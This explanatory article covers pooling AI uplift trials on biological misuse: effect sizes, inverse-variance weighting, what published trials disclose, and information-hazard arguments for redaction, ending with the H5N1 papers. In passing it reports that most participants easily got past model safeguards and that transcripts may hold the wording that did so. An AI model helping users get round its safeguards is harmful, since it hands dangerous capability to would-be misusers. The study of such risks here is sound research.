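# Pooling AI Uplift Trials When Security Redactions and Confidential Data Stand in the Way

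## Uplift trials and how their results are combined

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. One group works with the AI system, another works without it (usually with ordinary internet access), and researchers compare the results. AI developers and governments use these trials mainly to judge the risk of misuse, meaning whether a model would help someone with little training do something dangerous, most often in biology. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is a little misleading, because some trials find that access to AI does not help.

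Most of the trials are too small to support firm conclusions on their own. Medicine has long used meta-analysis to combine the results of small trials statistically, and the same mathematics can be applied to uplift trials. But a meta-analysis needs certain numbers and descriptions from every trial, and the people who run uplift trials often withhold some of them. They may fear an information hazard (a risk that arises from spreading true information), or want to protect commercial secrets or participants' privacy. How much an omission matters depends on where the missing item would have been used in the calculation.

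### One trial, four effect sizes

Suppose 100 adults with no accounting training each fill in a practice tax return. Researchers randomly assign 50 of them to work with an AI system and the internet, and the other 50 to work with the internet alone. They assign people at random because those who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. A grader who does not know which group a return came from marks it out of 100, and 65 is a pass. In the AI group, 20 people pass and the mean score is 60. In the internet-only group, 10 people pass and the mean score is 48. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary around the mean, is 20 in both groups.

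An effect size is a number stating how far the two groups differ. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the handbook that the medical-review organisation Cochrane publishes, define several, of which four matter here:

- **Risk ratio**, the share of people who succeed in one group divided by the share in the other: (20/50) ÷ (10/50) = 2.0.
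- **Odds ratio**, which compares successes per failure: (20/30) ÷ (10/40) = 2.67.
- **Ratio of means**, one average score divided by the other: 60 ÷ 48 = 1.25.
- **Standardised mean difference**, the gap between the averages in units of the standard deviation: (60 − 48) ÷ 20 = 0.6.

All four describe the same 100 tax returns. A reader who mistakes the odds ratio for a risk ratio will think AI made a pass 2.67 times as likely, when it made a pass twice as likely. Higgins and colleagues say this error is common in published reports.

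Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio of human-with-AI to human-alone performance as the main measure of uplift, partly because it has no units and so allows comparison across tasks. That is somewhat optimistic, because Higgins and colleagues accept a ratio of means across different scales only where the scales have comparable lower limits. Upper limits matter too, since no AI system in the tax example could produce a ratio above 100 ÷ 48, or 2.08. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect a trial might need to detect, but no trial could reach it on a test where unaided people average more than 20%. If unaided people score zero, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a flag for a new capability, which is reasonable as an alarm, but an infinite ratio can't be averaged with other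 results.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

If the researchers repeated the tax trial with another 100 people, they would get a somewhat different answer because of sampling error. The standard error is the expected size of that error. For ratios, statisticians calculate it on the natural-logarithm scale, where a halving and a doubling cancel out. Higgins and colleagues illustrate this with 0.5 and 2, whose plain average is 1.25 but whose logarithms, −0.69 and 0.69, average to zero.

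In the tax trial, the standard error of the log risk ratio is √(1/20 − 1/50 + 1/10 − 1/50), or 0.33. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives 0.69 ± 0.65 on the log scale, or a risk ratio between 1.04 and 3.83. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio. An interval that includes a risk ratio of 1 is compatible with no effect.

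If the trial were half the size, with 25 people in each group and 10 and 5 passes, the risk ratio would still be 2.0, but the standard error would rise to 0.47 and the interval would widen to 0.80 to 5.01. Because that interval includes 1, the trial could no longer rule out "no effect", even though the pass rates are the same. Halving a standard error takes about four times as many people.

### Why the trials are small

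Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift trials, in fields from biosecurity to education. The 16 studies they discussed had a median sample of 110 people, and only three had more than 1,000. Misuse trials tend to be smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists published studies with 8, 10, 57 and 100 participants, and one with 15 teams.

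Recruitment is part of the reason. Researchers cannot recruit actual malicious actors, and suitable stand-ins may be scarce or costly. One of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed had used law students to study legal work because practising lawyers' time cost too much. Laboratory trials also require equipment, supervision and weeks of attendance.

Vaccaro and colleagues observe that models advance week to week, while a large study with human participants can take months. The model may also change during the trial. Another interviewee described a model that started refusing more requests after an update, with the earlier version no longer available. Researchers can rerun a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, on each new model, but they have to find new participants to repeat an uplift trial. Paying for a larger sample therefore gives a more precise result about a model that its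 developer may already have replaced.

The resulting samples are much smaller than the usual calculations require. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury et al., 2026) advises researchers without better information to plan for a standardised mean difference of 0.3 to 0.4, and to require a p-value below 0.005 for new claims. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if AI had no effect.) At that threshold, the standard formula gives roughly 170 to 300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Even the largest laboratory trial of novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 on its main outcome, because so few people in either group completed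 the work.

A small trial that finds "no significant difference" has not shown that AI makes no difference. The results of the half-sized tax trial, for example, are compatible with both a slight handicap and a fivefold gain. Vaccaro and colleagues instead recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers state in advance the range of effects they would regard as harmless, then check whether the data rule out anything beyond it. A small trial will often fail that check, as it should, because its data are compatible with a wide range of effects.

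Small trials can also overstate an effect. With a standard error of 0.47, only an estimated ratio above about 2.5 would be a significant increase at the usual 5% level. If the true ratio were 1.5, every significant increase would overstate it by at least two-thirds. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Small trials are even less able to show who benefits, since Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing whether an effect differs between subgroups takes about four times the sample needed to test the main effect.

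### Pooling several trials

The most common method of combination is inverse-variance pooling, which Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, set out in another chapter of the Cochrane handbook. Each trial supplies an effect size y and its standard error s. The analyst gives each trial a weight and takes the weighted average:

weight w = 1 / s²

pooled effect = Σ(w × y) / Σw

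standard error of the pooled effect = 1 / √Σw

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the trials". More precise trials get larger weights, and these weights make the pooled estimate as precise as possible. The effects must all be of the same type, with ratios entered as logarithms.

Take three invented trials, A, B and C, with log ratios of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Trial | Log ratio | Standard error | Ratio (95% interval) | Weight | Share of weight |
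|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.22 (0.56–2.68) | 6.25 | 29% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.65 (0.92–2.97) | 11.11 | 52% |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.46 (0.92–6.55) | 4.00 | 19% |
| Pooled | 0.487 | 0.216 | 1.63 (1.07–2.49) | 21.36 | 100% |

The weighted sum is 6.25 × 0.2 + 11.11 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.9 = 10.41. Dividing by the total weight, 21.36, gives a log ratio of 0.487, or a ratio of 1.63. The pooled interval excludes 1, even though each trial's own interval includes it, so three teams that each reported "no significant uplift" would together have evidence of uplift.

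That interval rests on the assumption that the three trials estimate one and the same effect. Uplift could easily differ between them, with different models, tasks and people, and the name for real variation of this kind, beyond sampling error, is heterogeneity. A random-effects analysis allows for it by treating the true effects as draws from a distribution with variance τ² and changing the weights:

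random-effects weight w = 1 / (s² + τ²)

Adding the same τ² to every trial's variance makes the weights more equal and the pooled interval wider. The pooled figure then estimates the average of effects that vary across trials.

The analyst estimates τ² from the scatter of the results. The simplest method multiplies each trial's squared distance from the pooled effect by the trial's inverse-variance weight, then adds up the products. For A, B and C the total is 1.20, which is less than the 2 or so that chance alone would produce (the number of trials minus one). The estimate of τ² is therefore zero, and the random-effects answer matches the one in the table.

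Three trials are a poor basis for that estimate, however. If the true τ² were 0.1, meaning that effects typically differed from the average by a factor of about 1.4, the pooled ratio would be 1.65 with an interval from 0.93 to 2.90, which no longer excludes "no effect". Deeks and colleagues advise comparing methods when there are only two or three studies. One alternative, the Hartung–Knapp–Sidik–Jonkman adjustment, gives an interval from 0.79 to 3.35 here. They warn that with so few studies the adjusted interval may be too wide and the ordinary one too narrow. So the three trials support some uplift provided that they measured nearly the same thing, which the numbers alone cannot establish.

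Analysts have to judge from descriptions of the trials whether they are similar enough to pool. Deeks and colleagues advise pooling only when the participants, interventions, comparisons and outcomes are similar enough for the average to be meaningful. Together these define a trial's estimand, the exact quantity it estimates. For an uplift trial, that means specifying the people, the task, the AI access, the comparison group and the scoring method. A difference in the comparison group alone can change the estimand. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described some control groups with basic internet search and others with access to human experts or different software, so some trials may measure uplift over a search engine and others uplift over a human adviser, which are different quantities.

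Trials need not be identical to be pooled. Medical reviewers sometimes average trials of different drugs in one class because their question is about the class. Averaging trials of several AI models could likewise make sense if the question is how much a given year's models helped novices, but the analyst would still have to know that all the participants were novices.

### Aggregate data and participant-level data

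Everything so far needs only aggregate data, meaning study-level summaries. For passes and failures in the tax trial, four numbers are enough (20 of 50 and 10 of 50). Scores need six numbers, which are the mean, standard deviation and size of each group. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to report these, along with exact p-values, so that others can combine the results.

Participant-level data have one record per person, so the tax trial would have 100 rows, each with a group, a score, perhaps the person's previous experience with AI, and sometimes a transcript of the conversation with the model. With these records, an analyst can change the pass mark to match another trial's, or check whether beginners gained more than experienced users. *Individual participant data* (Tierney, Stewart and Clarke, 2024) describes these advantages, but also reports that medical reviews built on such records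 typically take at least two years. Estimating an average effect often doesn't require participant-level data. *Individual participant data meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses based on aggregate data* (Tudur Smith, Marcucci and colleagues) concludes that the two approaches give similar results in many cases, and advises trying aggregate data first.

Redaction, the withholding of part of a study's methods, results or data from the public version, can remove different inputs to a pooled estimate. Some omissions make the estimate impossible to calculate. It can still be calculated without a description of the task, so it is easy to produce a number that nobody can interpret.

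| What the public version leaves out | What an outside analyst loses |
|---|---|
| Success counts or mean scores, with no effect size in their place | The effect itself |
| Group sizes, with no interval or exact p-value in their place | The standard error, and so the weight: "40% against 20%" gives a risk ratio of 2 for groups of 25 or of 50 |
| Standard deviations of scores, with no interval or exact p-value in their place | The standardised mean difference and its standard error; the ratio of means survives, but without a weight |
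| The task, scoring, model, participants or comparison group | The grounds for thinking that the trials ask similar questions |
| Participant-level records | Rescoring and most subgroup analysis; ordinary pooling still works |
| The whole trial | Every input, including the knowledge that something is missing |

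## What published uplift trials disclose and withhold

Independent researchers have published the fullest accounts of uplift trials. AI developers mostly describe theirs in system cards, the reports they release with new models, which include safety test results. Some of these descriptions are a page or two long, and at least one developer has mentioned uplift testing without giving any figures.

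### Active Site's laboratory trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the best-documented trial between June and August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks: pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together the tasks model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, although the researchers used no dangerous virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to work with the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

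The main outcome was completion of all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a risk ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 53 people with AI succeeded, compared with 42 without. The researchers also split the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

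Hong and colleagues published counts, so readers can calculate the standard errors, which on the log scale are 0.65 for the main outcome and 0.13 for cell culture. An inverse-variance pool would give the cell-culture result about 25 times the weight of the main result, even though both come from the same participants. The choice of outcomes to publish can matter as much as the size of the trial. Someone who saw only the main outcome would have a very imprecise estimate and no sign that AI had helped with anything.

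The researchers registered their main analysis before the trial began and a full statistical plan before they learned who was in which group. They published the code for the analysis and the random assignment. They also gave exact pass marks and reported changes to them, such as lowering the mark for virus production after the trial ended but before they could know which group would benefit.

The main gap is participant-level data. The paper's data-availability section lists the registration documents but no file of individual records. The code comes with instructions for reproducing the analyses, but Hong and colleagues do not say whether it also comes with the records needed to run it. Based on the published description, the participant-level data are not public, and they give no reason. This matters little for a single pass-or-fail outcome, but the published counts do not show whether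 the people who succeeded at cell culture also succeeded at cloning, or what they had asked the AI models. The researchers did collect chat logs, search histories and laboratory notebooks.

An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national-security experts assessed the ethical risks of publishing the trial and authorised publication. Two funders each had a representative on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers. Employees of several developers also helped design the trial, so it was not wholly separate from the industry, though it was independent of any one developer. According to Hong and colleagues, funders had no authority over how the researchers designed or ran the trial.

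### Scale AI and SecureBio's computer-based study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 biology novices working at computers. The researchers came mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one longer coding task, either with or without AI.

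People with AI scored higher on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory virology, they averaged 0.277, compared with 0.051 without AI. They also beat the expert average of 0.222, although the AI models alone often scored even higher.

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate overall, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.4. An analyst who pooled 4.16 with risk ratios would overstate the effect by about a fifth. Readers can catch this error only because the paper also gives the two accuracy levels.

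The number of participants is also hard to use. Each of the ten non-technical participants answered many questions, and answers from the same person tend to be similar. Treating every answer as a separate participant would make the result look far too precise, while treating the study as an ordinary trial of 57 people would ignore that ten of them served as their own comparison. The published interval is a better starting point than either count, provided its model handled the repeated answers properly.

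Some of the question sets are public and others are proprietary. For the proprietary sets, the main text gives each test's name and answer format, and an appendix describes them further. Zhang and colleagues state that they published aggregated results instead of operational detail that could help someone misuse biology. Their experience suggests another reason to keep questions private. A few participants found questions from two public sets, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and had to ask participants not to look up the answers to LAB-Bench.

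Outside analysts cannot inspect a test's private questions, but they can at least tell that two results concern the same test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 notes that the major developers share the Virology Capabilities Test through the Frontier Model Forum. The card reports an average score of 0.483 for the model working alone on the version of the test where a correct answer must include every true statement and no false ones.

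The one set on which AI did not help was a long virology design task, where people with AI averaged 0.534 and people without it averaged 0.582. Zhang and colleagues explain that they had given everyone the key scientific paper, which removed much of the searching that AI might have helped with. They also disclose that they accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for the human participants. Without those two facts, a reader could easily take the result as evidence that AI is no use for this kind of work.

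### Smaller and earlier trials

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot in which employees with no laboratory experience attempted a standard procedure with bacteria, some using an AI reasoning model and others only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues list the pilot among earlier laboratory studies that had ten participants or fewer, or lasted only a short time. Even with complete disclosure, a ten-person trial gives a very imprecise estimate. If three people out of five passed with AI and one out of five without, the risk ratio would be 3, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to about 20.

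The same list from Hong and colleagues includes work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The institute reported this work in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a broad survey of what AI models can do, rather than in a separate trial report.

Two trials from early 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have long since replaced the models tested. RAND, a US research organisation, had teams plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. Compared with the internet-only plans, those made with one model scored slightly lower and those made with the other slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, PhDs with access to the model scored an average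 of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither of these differences was statistically significant.

RAND's participants used models with their ordinary safeguards and ran into refusals, whereas OpenAI supplied a research version that refused less. RAND's trial therefore measured what people could get from a public product, while OpenAI's came closer to measuring what the model was capable of. An analyst who knew only that both trials compared "AI plus internet" with "internet" could easily average their results despite this difference.

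### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has published more about its uplift trials than other developers have. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of an index that compares AI companies' safety practices, describes the trial for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps. After this and other tests, Anthropic concluded in its *System card* (2025) that it could not rule out the model giving serious help to people with basic technical training, and it released the model with stricter protections, known as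 AI Safety Level 3.

Paskov and colleagues cite that card as an example of published results that omit key details of method for safety reasons. The vague group size is a small problem, because a standard error based on 8 people per group is only about 12% larger than one based on 10, all else equal. Readers can also partly reconstruct the effect size from the published scores. But without the list of steps that Deloitte used, it is much harder to judge whether those scores measured the same thing as another trial's.

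By February 2026, Anthropic had come to rely mainly on these trials and on expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities, to judge biological risk. It explains in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its automated biology tests could no longer show that a model fell below the next danger threshold, which concerns help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Both uplift trials in the card involved experts. Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of the model without safeguards, and used automated tests to check that this version had similar abilities to the released one.

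In the first trial, 20 molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological workflows. Expert graders scored the group with Claude roughly twice as high as the internet-only group. Anthropic had registered in advance that it would look for a significant difference between the groups and for at least some participants to succeed fully. The graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

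The total of 20 is not enough to work out the group sizes, because the card also compares people who used Claude Opus 4.6 with people who used its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and does not state whether the 20 include both. With the same spread of scores, a comparison of 7 people with 7 would have a standard error about a fifth larger than a comparison of 10 with 10. The text also gives no standard deviation, so a reader cannot weight the ratio of about 2 from the text alone.

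In the second trial, experts with PhD-level training wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus that the card does not name. Deloitte designed the task and the marking scheme, under which a protocol could contain up to 18 critical failures. Anthropic gives the following averages for people who used three of its models:

| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
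|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

The results improve with the time allowed, not with the order in which Anthropic released the models (4, 4.5, 4.6). Three averages are weak evidence, but Anthropic also warns that the difference in time may explain some of the difference in results. A fair comparison would compare each AI group with people who had the same number of days but no AI. Anthropic ran control groups and reports that people with Claude had significantly fewer critical failures. But the text gives neither the control groups' averages nor any group sizes, so only the charts could show how large the effect was.

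Anthropic also changed the threshold it uses to interpret this trial. It had previously registered that an average below 4.5 critical failures would be an important signal of increasing capability. In the card for Opus 4.6, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, on the grounds that the stricter figure better represents the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6. Two months later, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview, whose users averaged 4.3 critical failures, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the evaluations in its system card. If the marking scheme stayed the same, that average would be below the old threshold but well above the new one. Because Anthropic disclosed the change, its reason and the averages, readers can decide whether they agree and apply whichever threshold they prefer.

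Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) still includes human-run evaluations, which take up about two pages, compared with about eleven for automated biology tests. The company judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

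Nuclear and radiological testing is more closely guarded. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, evaluates Anthropic's models for these risks. To protect sensitive information, the agency shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic, and Anthropic does not publish the results. Whether the evaluations include uplift trials is not public.

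### Other developers

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded no human uplift trial for any of the other six companies it examined: DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. That count evidently leaves out OpenAI's trial with GPT-4. It is less clear whether it also leaves out a trial by Meta. Meta's published description of Llama 4, released in April 2025, mentions testing whether the model would make malicious actors more capable, but it gives no sample size or result and does not make clear what kind of trial took place.

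More recent documents from OpenAI and Google offer little to pool. Outside reviewers have drawn biology results from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 and Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. These results compare human experts with the model working alone, so they can show that a model knows a great deal, but they do not measure uplift.

### Trials that stay unpublished

Paskov and colleagues' interviews with practitioners in July and August 2025 give a rough idea of how many trials are never published. Of the 16 studies discussed, nine were already public and four were under review. The people responsible for the other three did not expect to publish them because of proprietary or security concerns.

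The true share is probably higher than three out of 16, because Paskov and colleagues started with published trials and asked the people they found to suggest others, which tends to miss researchers who work in secret. They contacted 53 people, and 16 agreed to an interview. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, despite repeated invitations to others in the industry. The researchers suspect this is because companies limit what their staff can disclose.

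The interviewees found published trials hard to interpret too. One complained that reports from developers often leave the basic procedure unclear: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" The same person could not tell whether participants had taken a multiple-choice exam or worked through an intensive planning exercise. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, published about six months after those interviews, does give time limits for both trials and describes what participants had to produce.

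Another interviewee noted that researchers outside the companies can sometimes secure the right to publish by contract. Paskov and colleagues caution that the terms depend on bargaining power, which researchers may lack when they need a developer's cooperation to run the trial.

### Which details are usually missing

The table compares the five trials with the most detailed public descriptions. "Spread" means a standard deviation, an interval, or counts from which an analyst can calculate one.

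| Trial | People per group | Task description | Outcome and spread | Participant-level data and code | Stated reason for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: laboratory tasks | 77 and 76 | Named tasks with exact pass marks | Pass counts, which supply the spread | No records listed; code public | None for the records |
| Zhang and colleagues: computer tasks | 10 people who switched; 47 divided between groups | Test names and formats; some questions proprietary | Accuracy, with an interval for the overall odds ratio | Neither listed in the main text | Detail could aid misuse |
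| Anthropic: acquisition plans, Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 | General description | Graded score; spread only partly recoverable | Neither | Safety, according to Paskov and colleagues |
| Anthropic: creative biology, Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 in total | General description | Ratio of about 2; no spread in the text | Neither | None |
| Anthropic: virology protocol, Claude Opus 4.6 | Not in the text | General description; virus not named | Averages with AI; no spread in the text | Neither | None |

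All five accounts describe the kind of people who took part, the general nature of the task, and at least the rough direction of the result. Four state that the comparison group had internet access, while the account of the virology protocol trial mentions only a control group. The independent trials report effect sizes with intervals, whereas Anthropic's 2026 trials report averages or a ratio without the numbers needed to weight them. None of the five accounts clearly offers participant-level data.

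Security can explain only some of these omissions. Anthropic does not name any virus in its protocol trial, presumably for security, but the text also leaves out the number of people in each group and the standard deviation of their scores, which contain no biological information. Anthropic gives no reason for leaving these out. It may have done so because system cards are written to support a decision about releasing a model, and their writers may not expect anyone to reuse the results.

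The independent trials can't replace the missing figures either. Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues studied novices, while both of Anthropic's 2026 trials studied people with PhD-level training. The independent trials also take longer to appear, so for now the results that are easiest to pool are for models that developers have already replaced. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 on models available the previous summer, and in the same month Anthropic released Opus 4.6 together with trial results for it.

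## Which details are dangerous to publish, and which are not

The security argument for redacting an uplift trial rests on the idea of an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts into several types. A data hazard comes from specific details, and Bostrom's example is a pathogen's genetic sequence. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or just the news that something is possible, because a capable person may be able to work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from pointing at facts that may already be public. Someone who wants to cause harm would otherwise have to search through many methods, and a publication that singles out a promising one shortens that search.

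An uplift trial can create both kinds of hazard. Any dangerous content is in the task, the marking scheme and the participants' work, while the attention hazard comes from the finding. Removing the standard deviation from a paper does not reduce the attention hazard, because a malicious reader will still learn that AI helped novices with virology. The only way to avoid that hazard altogether is to withhold the result.

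Zhang and colleagues faced that choice with their study of biology novices. Their impact statement describes the paper as a potential attention hazard because it shows that people with little training can perform at or above expert level with a general-purpose model. They published anyway, arguing that concealment would hold back the development of governance and safeguards. Their aggregated results still include the size of both cohorts, average scores for each set of tasks and an interval for the overall effect. The figure most likely to encourage a malicious reader is probably the 89.6% of participants with AI who gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, and no meta-analysis needs that figure.

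Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that it is valuable. For example, a report that gave scores for nine steps and blacked out the tenth would mark the tenth as worth investigating. It is safer to decide which types of detail to publish before the results are in, and then publish all the step scores or none of them.

### From task text to sample sizes

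Task text can be dangerous because it contains some of the planning that experts did to write it. A good task breaks a large project into manageable pieces and describes what a finished piece looks like. But the danger varies a lot. Hong and colleagues named their laboratory tasks and published exact pass marks, with an expert board's approval. When the text stays secret, analysts can't check whether two trials set people similar tasks. A short description lets them partly check this if it covers the type of task, the form of the answer, the time allowed and whether the same task appeared in an earlier trial.

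The grading rubric is usually more dangerous than the question because it contains the answers. A rubric that lists critical failures also shows which mistakes would ruin the work. If the rubric is withheld, an analyst can't tell what a point represents, but the trial's owner can still publish the number of items, the lowest and highest possible scores, the weight of each broad category and how closely the graders agreed.

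Transcripts of participants' conversations with an AI model may be the riskiest item to publish. They can contain the model's best answers and, if its safeguards were on, the wording that got past them. A synthesis of average effects doesn't need transcripts, although they are good evidence of how AI helped. Counts of what participants did can replace part of that evidence. Zhang and colleagues catalogued 28 kinds of behaviour, mostly from participants' written responses, and reported that 83.1% of participants with AI tried to verify what it told them.

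It is harder to decide whether to publish scores for separate tasks or steps. These scores show where AI helps most and where people still fail with it, so a malicious reader could learn what to use AI for and what to do some other way. But without them, an analyst loses a lot of information, such as the cell-culture result in Hong and colleagues' trial.

A compromise is to score each participant by the share of steps they completed, then publish the mean and standard deviation of those scores. The mark out of 100 in the tax example works in much the same way, since nobody could tell from the means and standard deviations which part of the form people found hard. The drawback is that every step counts equally towards the score. If a project depends on every step, one that everybody fails can matter more than all the others.

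Group mean scores or pass counts show a malicious reader roughly how well people did with AI, which adds a little to the attention the finding has already drawn. A developer that doesn't want to reveal the level of performance can publish only the logarithm of the ratio between the groups' results, with its standard error. That is enough for pooling, but a rise from 1% to 2% will then look the same as a rise from 40% to 80%.

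Decision thresholds are the scores at which a developer would treat a model as dangerous. Publishing them would give very little help to anyone trying to cause harm, though it would show which scores worry the developer. Analysts don't need thresholds to pool results, but anyone checking whether a developer followed its own policy does. Reporting only that a model scored "below the threshold" is a poor substitute, because it would have hidden Anthropic's change from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8.

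Knowing that each group had 20 people, or that their scores had a standard deviation of 15, seems unlikely to help a malicious reader. A developer that still prefers to hide these figures can instead publish the standard error of the effect, which is all an analyst needs to weight the result.

Participants' background is more useful to an analyst than to an attacker. An analyst has to know whether a trial tested novices or experts, whereas an attacker without a biology degree might only be encouraged to learn that similar people succeeded. Broad categories, such as "no biology after secondary school" or "PhD in a related field", are usually enough. More detailed descriptions mainly threaten participants' privacy, since a job title and a university may identify someone in a group of eight.

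### The case for broad redaction

Someone who favours broad redaction could accept most of this and still object that details which are harmless alone can be dangerous together. If one report gives the type of task, another the time limit and a third the step at which most people failed, a reader of all three could learn something that no single report revealed. Researchers may also fail to foresee how a determined reader could use a detail, and they cannot take back a publication. On this view, they should withhold anything the public does not plainly need, and scores by step should be among the first details they remove.

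The worry about step scores is only partly convincing. Suppose the tax return had five sections and AI helped only with deductions. A tax cheat who didn't know this could find out in an afternoon by asking the AI about all five. Step scores are more useful to an attacker when each attempt is slow, as in a laboratory, where a failure can waste weeks. There, the most useful scores might be those for the steps where AI did *not* help, because they show what a person would have to learn or pay someone else to do. This is a fair reason to publish only an average for a sensitive laboratory trial, but a much weaker reason to hide the scores on a written test.

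Separate disclosures can be dangerous together when they describe the same withheld information. For example, two partial accounts of a protocol can give a reader the whole protocol. Sample sizes and standard deviations don't carry this risk, because even a hundred trials' worth would reveal how precisely each trial measured its effect without revealing any step of the tasks.

The exceptions are statistics about extremes or individuals. A maximum score can reveal that one novice produced a complete plan, the kind of news Bostrom warns about when he describes idea hazards. In a very small group, the mean and standard deviation can narrow down what each person scored, which is a privacy problem. Publishing only the effect and its standard error reduces that problem.

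Broad redaction also creates a security problem. If nobody can combine the trials, governments and developers have worse evidence about the risk from AI, and may protect the public too little or restrict useful models for no reason. The case for redaction is good for protocols, rubrics and transcripts, reasonable for some step scores, and very weak for sample sizes and standard deviations.

### The H5N1 papers

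Biologists have argued before about publishing findings without methods. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* describing altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for people. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review the papers.

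In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members called this step unprecedented for the life sciences, in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The missing details could have helped scientists who monitored the virus in the wild, so the government promised to work on a secure way to share them with people who had a legitimate need.

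That system did not exist yet. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that the editors of both journals put off a decision until the government explained how genuine researchers would get the details. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that they agreed in principle to redact the papers, on the condition that the government develop a way to do this. In February 2012, an international meeting at the World Health Organization opposed publishing redacted versions in the near future, according to CIDRAP News' *Biosecurity panel chief voices mixed reaction to WHO meeting* (2012).

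By the time the board met again in March, officials had judged selective access too difficult to arrange. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* explains that this left the members to choose between full publication and none. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some clarifications.

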